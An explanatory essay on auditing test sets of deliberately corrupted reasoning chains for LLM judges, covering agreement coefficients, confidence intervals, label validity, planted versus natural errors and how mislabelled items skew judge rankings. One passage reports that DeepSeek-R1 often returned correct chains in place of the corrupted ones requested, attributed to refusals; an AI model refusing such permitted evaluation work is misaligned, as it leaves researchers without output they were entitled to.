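In the check of corrupted chains in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, two people judged the coherence of chains written by four models, 250 from each. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.93. If each of them passed roughly three quarters of the chains, they gave the same verdict on about 97%.

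Those two people and the Gemini model gave the same verdict on 925 of the 1,000 chains, finding 698 coherent and 227 incoherent. So the raters agreed almost perfectly that about a quarter of the chains were unreadable, off topic or gibberish. Even if all 75 disputed chains were coherent, the conformity rate on this question would be only 77%. The high kappa is still useful because it shows that the failures weren't just a matter of one person's taste.

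Neither number measures whether the chains were corrupted, since a chain with no error could still pass as coherent. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1, often returned a correct chain instead of a corrupted one. The paper also measures how often each model's corrupted chains turned another model's right answer into a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1's chains did this least often on every benchmark, which the paper attributes to the model's refusals. This is probably right, but counting the chains that contained an error would have settled it. The paper doesn't give a coherence rate for each model either, so most of the 227 failures could come from one model.

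### Four ways to score the same verdicts

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Two graders who pass nearly everything will usually match, whether or not they read carefully. Agreement coefficients therefore subtract an allowance for chance, $p_e$, and rescale the result:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The three coefficients below differ only in $p_e$. In the table, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of items that graders A and B pass, and $\pi$ is their average.

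| Coefficient | Allowance $p_e$ | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | $\pi_A\pi_B + (1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B)$ | Each grader keeps the same pass rate but decides independently of the other |
| Gwet's AC1 | $2\pi(1-\pi)$ | Graders guess on some items only, and guess less when the verdicts are lopsided |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | $1/2$ | Both graders toss a fair coin |

If the allowance for chance agreement is one half, the adjusted kappa is $2p_o - 1$. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) points out that this value depends only on the observed agreement, $p_o$. It therefore puts percent agreement on a different scale without adding information.

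Now suppose two graders audit 100 pairs.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| A fails | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 92 pairs. For kappa, the allowance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16.$$

For AC1, the allowance is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives (0.92 − 0.095) / 0.905 ≈ 0.91. The adjusted kappa is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. Agreement on the same 100 verdicts can therefore look poor or excellent, depending on the coefficient. If the graders had both passed 46 pairs and both failed 46, with the same eight disagreements, all three coefficients would be 0.84.

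Audits tend to produce the lopsided table because graders see the pairs late in the process. By then the tester has picked sound source chains, and a program or a second model has usually removed the obvious failures, so most of the remaining pairs deserve a pass. *ragR* (2026), which presents an R software package, explains that kappa then depends almost entirely on the few pairs that somebody fails. In the example, a change to one pair shifts kappa considerably. If the graders had agreed on no fails and 92 passes, kappa would be −0.04. If they had agreed on two fails and 90 passes, it would be 0.29. Percent agreement stays at 92% and AC1 at 0.91 in both cases.

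Kappa is also uninformative when a grader never fails anything. If A passes every item, the two graders agree exactly on the items that B passes, so $p_o = \pi_B$. The allowance for chance agreement is also $\pi_B$, so kappa is zero whatever B does. This happened in parts of the audit in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms from AI through social media comments. The paper reports consistently strong reliability based on percent agreement and AC1. That is too generous for the parts where one annotator's ratings never varied, because there is no evidence that this annotator could recognise a fault. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes two such graders as agreeing 100% of the time and being useless.

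A simpler statistic, how often one grader fails a pair when the other does, is closer to what a tester wants to know. In the 100-pair table, the graders gave ten "fail" verdicts in total, and two of those were on the same pair, so the rate is 20%. The equivalent rate for "pass" is 182 out of 190, or 96%.

### Two thousand medical answers

For *BANTMEDQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected medical questions that people in Bangladesh had posted online in Bangla, English or a mixture, and had doctors answer them. Two other doctors then independently rated each of the 2,000 answers as adequate or not. Both approved 1,804 answers and both rejected 4. They disagreed on the other 192, each approving 96 that the other rejected.

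Agreement was 0.904, AC1 was 0.894 and the adjusted kappa was 0.808, but Cohen's kappa was −0.011. Each set of ratings had 100 rejections among the 2,000 answers, or 5%. The two sets had 4 rejections in common, while independent sets would have 100 × 100 / 2,000 = 5 on average.

Kappa is informative here even though the ratings are very lopsided. Ahmed and colleagues call it uninformative for that reason, though they don't claim high agreement beyond chance. Lopsided ratings don't force kappa to zero. If half of each set's rejections had been shared, 50 instead of 4, kappa would have been 0.47. The 95% interval for the actual value runs from −0.050 to 0.029, so with 2,000 answers there is little doubt that the rejections overlapped hardly more than they would by chance. The doctors may have applied different standards of completeness, or some may have rated hastily, at about a minute per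 answer.

The dataset keeps only the answers that both doctors approved. As Ahmed and colleagues say, this rule is conservative, because a disagreement removes an answer. But if the rejections were unrelated to quality, the rule removed sound and faulty answers at the same rate and did not change the proportion of faulty answers.

A smaller audit in the same paper has nearly the same kappa but should be interpreted differently. Two annotators checked whether 500 questions had kept their meaning after a Gemini model rewrote them in standard Bangla or English, which is close to an audit of label-preserving edits. Both passed 490 questions, and each rejected 5 that the other passed, so agreement was 98% and kappa was −0.010. With so few rejections, the number shared by chance would average 0.05, so one would expect them to share none whether or not they reliably recognise the same faults.

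The published interval for that kappa, from −0.016 to −0.004, is far too narrow, so it isn't firm evidence that agreement was slightly worse than chance. If the annotators had shared just one of their five rejections, kappa would have been 0.19.

### Which coefficient to trust

The case against kappa is that it mixes the graders' skill with the quality of the material. Two graders who each judge any pair correctly 97% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on 94% of pairs. If half the pairs are faulty, their kappa is 0.88. If only 1% are faulty, it falls to 0.23, although the graders haven't changed. AC1 rises from 0.88 to 0.94, and the adjusted kappa stays at 0.88. Under kappa, a tester who supplies cleaner pairs gets a worse reliability score, which seems unfair.

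*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article about this pattern, reports that Gwet, who proposed AC1, attributes it to kappa's allowance for chance. AC1 instead assumes that a grader is certain about some items and tosses a fair coin for the rest. If at least one of two graders tosses a coin, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which at least one guesses. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as $4\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of verdicts that are passes. The estimate is 1 when half the verdicts are passes and close to 0 when nearly all are, because graders who pass 95% of items can't be tossing a coin for many of them. The allowance for chance is half the estimate, or $2\pi(1-\pi)$.

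A careless auditor who expects good pairs will pass almost everything rather than toss a fair coin, and AC1 treats this as a sign of certainty. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give the example of two graders who each pass 90 items out of 100 and never fail the same one. They agree on 80 items, the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The paper also points out that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate *disagree*, so it is odd to subtract it from an agreement rate.

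The medical answers show the same problem. If two doctors each reject 5% of the answers, they must agree on at least 90% of them, so the observed agreement of 90.4% was close to the minimum. If they each rejected 5% at random, their AC1 would be about 0.895, and the observed AC1 was 0.894.

Another team's paper, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), reports a contrasting case in which annotators answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question only 11.8% of the time. Their agreement was 0.411 by kappa and 0.846 by AC1. The table compares these figures with the other examples. The rarer verdict is "yes" for this question and rejection for the others. Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones.

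| Audit | Agreement | Expected from pass rates alone | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented 100 pairs | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, answers | 90.4% | 90.5% | −0.01 | 0.89 | 4% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, rewritten questions | 98% | 98% | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0% |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | 88% | 79% | 0.41 | 0.85 | 48% |

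AC1 and percent agreement both rank the annotators in the last row below the doctors who rated the medical answers. Kappa ranks the annotators higher, which is the right order for an audit meant to find faulty pairs. When one of these annotators said "yes", another did so about half the time, while the doctors' rejections matched 4% of the time.

A low kappa still doesn't prove that the graders are poor. The two graders who are right 97% of the time have a kappa of 0.23 when 1% of the pairs are faulty, because about three quarters of each grader's rejections are then false alarms. The low kappa is a good reason to doubt individual rejections, even though both graders are accurate overall.

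Another argument for AC1 is that it varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner (2026) in *Multi-Label Agreement*. They also cite Vach and Gerke's reply that switching to AC1 changes the quantity being estimated instead of repairing kappa. They advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and publishing it with the raw agreement, the share of each verdict and at least one alternative coefficient. Without that rule, researchers can report whichever coefficient looks best. The easiest way to follow most of this advice is to print the four counts, as Ahmed and colleagues did, since readers can calculate every coefficient from them.

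Verbal labels cause a separate problem. Many papers use the Landis and Koch scale, which turns kappa values into words such as "substantial" and "almost perfect". *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in video, applies the scale to AC1 values between 0.782 and 0.947. Vach and Gerke object to using it for AC1 because AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same verdicts, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. The doctors' AC1 of 0.894 would count as almost perfect on the Landis and Koch scale.

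A tester who wants to know whether graders recognise the same faults needs more faults in the sample. In Jarmak's example, 20 of every 1,000 items are clearly defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. Missing one of them changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests a stratified sample instead, for example 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items. In an audit of matched pairs, the tester could add pairs with known faults and leave them out when calculating the conformity rate.

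### How much a sample can show

A conformity rate from a sample also needs an interval. Suppose 96 of 100 randomly chosen pairs conform. The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, runs from 92% to almost 100%. It works badly near the ends of the scale, and if all 100 pairs conform, it shrinks to a single point at 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

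$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 96 out of 100, this gives 90.2% to 98.4%. The true fault rate could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to almost 10%.

If the graders find no faults at all in $n$ pairs, the tester can solve the formula behind Ballı's reading rule for the fault rate, $f$, instead of the sample size. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible fault rate is

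$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so 100 clean pairs are still compatible with a fault rate of about 3%.

| Pairs read | 95% interval if 96% conform | Highest plausible fault rate if none is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80.5% to 99.3% | 11% |
| 50 | 86.5% to 98.9% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 90.2% to 98.4% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 93.6% to 97.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 94.6% to 97.0% | 0.3% |

Reading four times as many pairs roughly halves the width of the interval. These figures assume a random sample from a much larger dataset, and they account only for sampling error, not for errors in the graders' verdicts.

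They also assume that the pairs are independent, which fails when several chains come from one problem. If the pencil problem has a wrong reference answer, every chain built on it inherits the mistake. Suppose a sample of $n$ chains has $m$ from each problem, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between faults in chains from the same problem. A standard approximation for the number of independent chains that would be equally informative is

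$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose a tester audits 100 chains, five from each of 20 problems. If faults in chains from the same problem are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and the sample is equivalent to 100 independent chains. If the five chains from a problem always all pass or all fail, $\rho$ is 1 and the sample is equivalent to only 20. With $\rho$ at 0.5 it is equivalent to about 33, and a conformity rate of 96% then has an interval from about 83% to 99%. The tester rarely knows $\rho$ in advance, so the safest plan is to read one chain from each of 100 problems. If the tester has already done the audit, they can estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole problems instead of single chains.

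An overall agreement rate can hide a weak spot, just as the combined fault rate in the *EST-PRM* audit did. In *AnyGroundBench*, a second annotator agreed with the original quality checks 91% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for sports videos and 83% for surgery. Disagreement was more than three times as common for surgery as for sports.

The conformity rate for each kind of edit also needs its own interval. Suppose the 100 audited pairs contain 25 each of four kinds of edit, and all four faults are in the shuffled chains. The overall rate is 96%, but the rate for shuffles is 84%, with an interval from 65% to 94%. Chance alone would put all four faults in one kind of edit only about 1% of the time, so the tester should look for a cause in the shuffling program. Graders found no faults in the other three kinds, but with only 25 pairs each, any of them could still have a fault rate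 as high as 11%. To lower that limit to 5%, graders would have to read 59 pairs of each kind, 236 in all, and find no faults.

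## What can an audit not establish about the dataset?

Even if graders read every pair in a test set and agree that all of them follow the generation rubric, their audit does not establish that the dataset measures how robust a judge is. That conclusion depends on five premises, and an audit tests none of them fully.

| Premise | What the audit contributes | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
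| Graders notice violations | The violations they reported | Pairs with known faults, mixed into the audit |
| The rubric gives the right labels | Almost nothing, because graders apply the rubric as written | Verdicts from experts who haven't seen the rubric, or a proof checker |
| The edits resemble faults that judges will meet | Whether the text reads naturally | Natural errors that people have labelled |
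| The items cover the range of those faults | A count of each kind of edit | A count of the errors in the judge's real workload |
| Judges react to the intended feature | Possible cues, such as an awkward join | Control versions and comparisons with other tests |

A dataset can therefore pass its audit even if its labels are wrong. Suppose the rubric says that deleting "36 + 5 = 41" makes the pencil chain faulty. Graders can confirm that the step is gone from every copy, but a judge that accepts the chain may still be right, because any reader can supply the addition.

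### Violations that graders miss

Missing steps are the hardest violations to notice, as the VAIR graders and the readers in *Critical or Compliant?* showed. Those readers flagged 39.4% of omissions and 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. What they flagged also depended on the explanation's verdict and wording. They flagged 31% of omissions when the explanation ended in the benchmark's verdict and 48% when it ended in the opposite one. Confident wording lowered the share of explanations in which they reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%.

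If a fifth of the deletions removed nothing that mattered, an audit by readers like these would probably miss it. At the rates above, readers who didn't know about the edit would flag 34.6% of the chains instead of 39.4%. With 100 readings, the standard error is about five points, as large as that difference.

Auditors who see the deleted step have a much easier job because they don't have to notice that it's missing. They only have to decide whether the argument needs it and whether a reader could supply it. This seems a good enough reason to show them the edit, at least for deletions. The tester should still slip in some pairs whose edit is known to have failed, to guard against hasty approval.

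These auditors no longer test whether a reader would notice the gap. That matters if the tester wants to compare judges with people, or to claim that the planted faults would trouble a human reader. A gap that nobody notices could be trivial or dangerous. *Critical or Compliant?* suggests that readers left some of its omissions unflagged because they thought the missing step was too obvious to mention.

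Measuring how noticeable a planted error is requires a separate group of readers who haven't seen the edit. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) has a useful format, in which participants first mark where the error is and then choose its type from five options. This separates readers who found the planted error from those who objected to something else.

### A clear rubric can still be wrong

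Graders who apply a rubric perfectly will reproduce its mistakes. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) shows how much judges' measured performance depends on the label. It deleted a required computational step from worked solutions and asked judges whether the answer followed. Depending on the model, judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. If the right label is "faulty", they did very badly. But the paper calls a pass defensible when a reader can infer the missing step from the rest of the solution, because the question was whether the answer follows, not whether every step is shown.

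The largest judge in that experiment flagged 29.3% of invented facts but only 4.7% of deletions. The 4.7% is a detection rate only if every deletion broke the argument, and confirming that each step is gone doesn't establish that.

A tester might try to fix the labels by making the rubric clearer. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five models as judges. They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite only those. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which criteria were rewritten.

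The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not rise along with their agreement with each other. The rank correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. The interval leaves room for a small improvement, and three of the five judges, including the one that rewrote the criteria, came from the same family. Still, Han and Kim offer a convincing explanation. The rewriting model had no information about which reading of an unclear criterion the experts had in mind, so it picked one, and the judges converged on that reading.

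Human graders can do the same thing if the tester keeps revising the rubric until the graders agree. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear rules, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those rules should mean. For reasoning chains, the tester could ask subject experts who have never seen the generation rubric to grade some chains under the judge's instructions. If the experts pass most of the chains with deletions, the rubric has the wrong label for those chains.

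A program can provide some of this evidence for chains in symbolic logic. Chi and Wang use a prover to test whether each corrupted step follows from the steps before it, and they discard the chain if it does. A check like this would have caught "4! = 24", a true statement that C²-Faith used as a corrupted step. It doesn't help with rubrics about relevance or clarity, which a prover can't test.

The number of wrong labels an audit finds also depends on how strict the check is. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), three models rechecked suspect labels in a public set of paired responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of the models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

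### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers plant errors so that they know where each one is. Natural errors can appear anywhere, often several at a time. A judge may handle planted errors better than the natural ones it will encounter in use.

For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers, 16 for each of 14 problems. They also had various models answer the same problems while imitating a student, and human experts marked both sets. The table shows how often each judge's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points.

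| Judge | Model-written answers | Students' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers. Unclear marking rules don't explain this, because a second human marker, given 50 of the students' answers, never differed from the first by two points. Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because when a model rewrote 72 badly marked answers in a standard format, 64 stayed badly marked.

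Two things complicate the comparison. The students' answers, unlike the model-written ones, went through handwriting recognition and clean-up by a language model, which may have damaged the text, although the team checked it against the scans. Some of the gap also comes from disagreement over how heavily to penalise a mistake, which accounted for 26 of Gemini's 64 worst disagreements. In one case Gemini identified a student's algebra mistake but gave 11 points out of 14 because it credited the later work, while the expert gave 2. A pass-or-fail test would have counted many of those disagreements as detections.

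The models also made their errors while solving the problem, rather than having them planted, so the study compares human errors with natural model errors. Its lesson that success on one source of errors is poor evidence of success on another therefore applies only indirectly to matched pairs. A judge that will only grade models may not need to handle students' reasoning.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared planted errors with natural ones in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on worked multiplications and Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the examples, a program had planted wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. The researchers hoped this would teach the models to catch their own mistakes. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and by about ten on Sudoku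 for two of the models.

The planted errors looked realistic by an unusually strict standard. In 10,000 attempts, the program reproduced at least 95% of each model's natural multiplication errors, digit for digit. But Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and only 20% of the natural ones, which came from a copy of the model trained without planted errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. The program placed its errors at random, whereas a model is more likely to make errors in some places than in others.

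This experiment used very small models trained on toy tasks. A model may also be unusually bad at seeing errors it would make itself, which is less of a problem for a separate judge. But the experiment does undermine the argument that an edit must be realistic because models sometimes write the same wrong line, and auditors rely on roughly that argument when they approve an edit as plausible.

Tests with artificial errors might still rank judges correctly even if the scores are too high, and a tester may only need to know which judge is better. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this idea on automatic measures of text quality. They had a model rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They then ranked the measures twice, once by how closely their scores followed the damage and once by how closely they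 followed human ratings, and correlated the two rankings.

In question answering, the correlation reached 0.96 for Czech and for Slovak, but no more than 0.82 for Ukrainian. For summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending largely on which model corrupted the text. For translation from English into Czech, it was below 0.5. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian, it looked excellent, at up to 0.95, but Eigler and colleagues explain that one family of measures discards Cyrillic letters. Those measures were so bad that any method would have ranked them last.

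The results in *RealMath-Eval* fit this reply fairly well. Gemini and Qwen swap places between the two columns, but GPT-5.2 stays third and DeepSeek fourth. So a ranking from artificial errors is more trustworthy than the scores behind it, especially when the judges are far apart. However, none of the measures that Eigler and colleagues ranked was a judge of reasoning, and the correlations varied too much for a tester to assume a good one. To check, the tester needs some natural errors with human labels, which artificial errors were supposed to make unnecessary. A few hundred may be enough if the tester uses them only to check the ranking.

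### The mix of faults

Even if each edit is realistic, the set may contain the wrong mixture. Let $w_k$ be the share of faults of kind $k$ and $a_k$ the judge's detection rate for that kind. Its overall detection rate is

$$\sum_k w_k a_k.$$

The model judge in *Critical or Compliant?* caught 31% of omissions, 75% of contradictions and 82% of invented details when given a general instruction to look for errors. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 63%. If 60% of the errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly, it would score 50%. The second mixture may be closer to real use, because omissions were the most common error when the researchers profiled the explanations of six models.

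An audit can confirm that the set has 40 items of each kind, but not how much weight each kind should get, which depends on the judge's actual workload. If a model does the counting, whatever it systematically misses will affect the result, so people should check a sample.

A judge's score can also depend on which examples of one kind of fault the set contains. Mittal and Arike found that o4-mini caught replaced steps in C²-Faith more often when they contained fractions, roots and other concrete mathematics than when they were full of procedural words such as "let" and "substitute". A set made mostly from calculations would make o4-mini look better than a set made from verbal arguments would.

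A large set of edits by one model may also be less varied than it seems. Mao and colleagues converted the students' errors and the model-written errors into vectors that represent their meaning. The average distance to neighbouring errors was 35% smaller for the model-written errors. After they removed the errors written by Qwen models, the difference fell to 15%, so some of the sameness came from that family of models.

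### What the judge reacts to

Graders can agree that an edit damages the reasoning while the judge reacts to something else in the text. One of the edits in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* deletes the last quarter of a solution and puts the correct answer back on a new line. The answer is still right, so a wrong answer can't explain why a judge rejects the result, but the visible break in the text might. Graders could report the break, but only a test of the judges would show whether it affects their verdicts. One such test would delete unneeded closing remarks from a solution and put the answer back in the same way.

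Control insertions rule out particular causes, such as length or style, while comparing different tests gives broader evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two standard requirements. Tests meant to measure the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If judges' scores on a missing-step test correlate as strongly with their general knowledge as with their scores on another missing-step test, the tester has no evidence that finding missing steps is a separate ability.

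Estimating the correlation between two tests reliably takes more judges than most papers include. With seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. Published benchmarks often lack such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in the support for claims about what they measure.

### What leftover faults do to the scores

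An audit rarely removes every faulty pair, and the effect of those that remain is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of chains labelled corrupted that are in fact sound. Let $a$ be the share of truly corrupted chains that the judge flags, and $f$ its false alarm rate. The judge flags the truly corrupted chains at rate $a$ and the mislabelled ones at rate $f$, so its measured detection rate is

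$$D = (1-e)a + ef.$$

With $e = 0.10$, $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$, this gives 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865, so a judge that misses 5% of real faults seems to miss 13.5%. A perfect judge, with $a = 1$ and $f = 0$, would score 0.90, while one that flags everything would score 1.

For two judges, the measured gap is

$$D_1 - D_2 = (1-e)(a_1 - a_2) + e(f_1 - f_2).$$

If the judges' false alarm rates are equal, the gap only shrinks, by a tenth in this example. If the rates differ, the second term favours the judge with more false alarms. In the table, judge A has a true detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while judge B's rates are 93% and 30%.

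| Mislabelled chains | A's measured detection | B's measured detection | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 93.0% | +2.0 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 89.9% | +0.7 |
| 10% | 86.0% | 86.7% | −0.7 |
| 20% | 77.0% | 80.4% | −3.4 |

B overtakes A once about 7.4% of the chains are mislabelled. An audit in which 96 of 100 pairs conform can't rule out that much mislabelling, because its confidence interval includes fault rates of almost 10%.

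Subtracting the false alarm rate corrects the order:

$$D - f = (1-e)(a-f).$$

The leftover faults now shrink every judge's result by the same factor, so they can't change the ranking. With 10% mislabelled, A gets 81.0 points and B gets 56.7. The same holds if a share $g$ of the good chains contain faults that the judge flags at rate $a$, which makes the measured difference $(1-e-g)(a-f)$. This is another reason to test judges on good chains, besides measuring false alarms.

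The correction assumes that a judge flags mislabelled chains at the same rate, $f$, as other sound chains. But a failed edit may leave odd wording, and a judge sensitive to that wording will flag those chains more often. The faults may also be concentrated in one kind of edit. If a quarter of the deletions are harmless and all other edits work, a judge with $a = 0.95$ and $f = 0.10$ will seem to detect 74% of deletions and 95% of other edits. A blind audit is also most likely to miss such faults in deletions, because graders are worst at noticing missing steps.

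A tester who knows $a$ and $f$ from a separate, carefully checked sample can turn the formula around to estimate how many chains are truly corrupted:

$$1-e = \frac{D-f}{a-f}.$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which corrects a judge's count of failures for its known error rates. In the example, the estimate is 0.765 / 0.85 = 0.90. The estimator works best when the judge is accurate. With $a - f$ at 0.85, a one-point error in $D$ moves the estimate by 1.2 points, but if $a - f$ were 0.10, the same error would move the estimate by ten points.

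Correcting a test set's labels can change which judge scores higher. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities instead of text. On 240 answers labeled as either supported by a source or invented, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. A team member then rechecked every answer on which either judge had disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%. Of the 26 answers on which both judges had disagreed with the label, 24 had labels that the evidence didn't support. The corrected scores are probably a little high, because the team rechecked almost none of the answers on which both judges had matched the label.

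Judges' results can therefore help find faults that the graders missed. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's ability from the same table of results, and flags items whose results don't fit. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit found, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land suggests that the reward model may have trained on the benchmark's data or been tuned too closely to it, in which case its wrong verdicts were raising its score.
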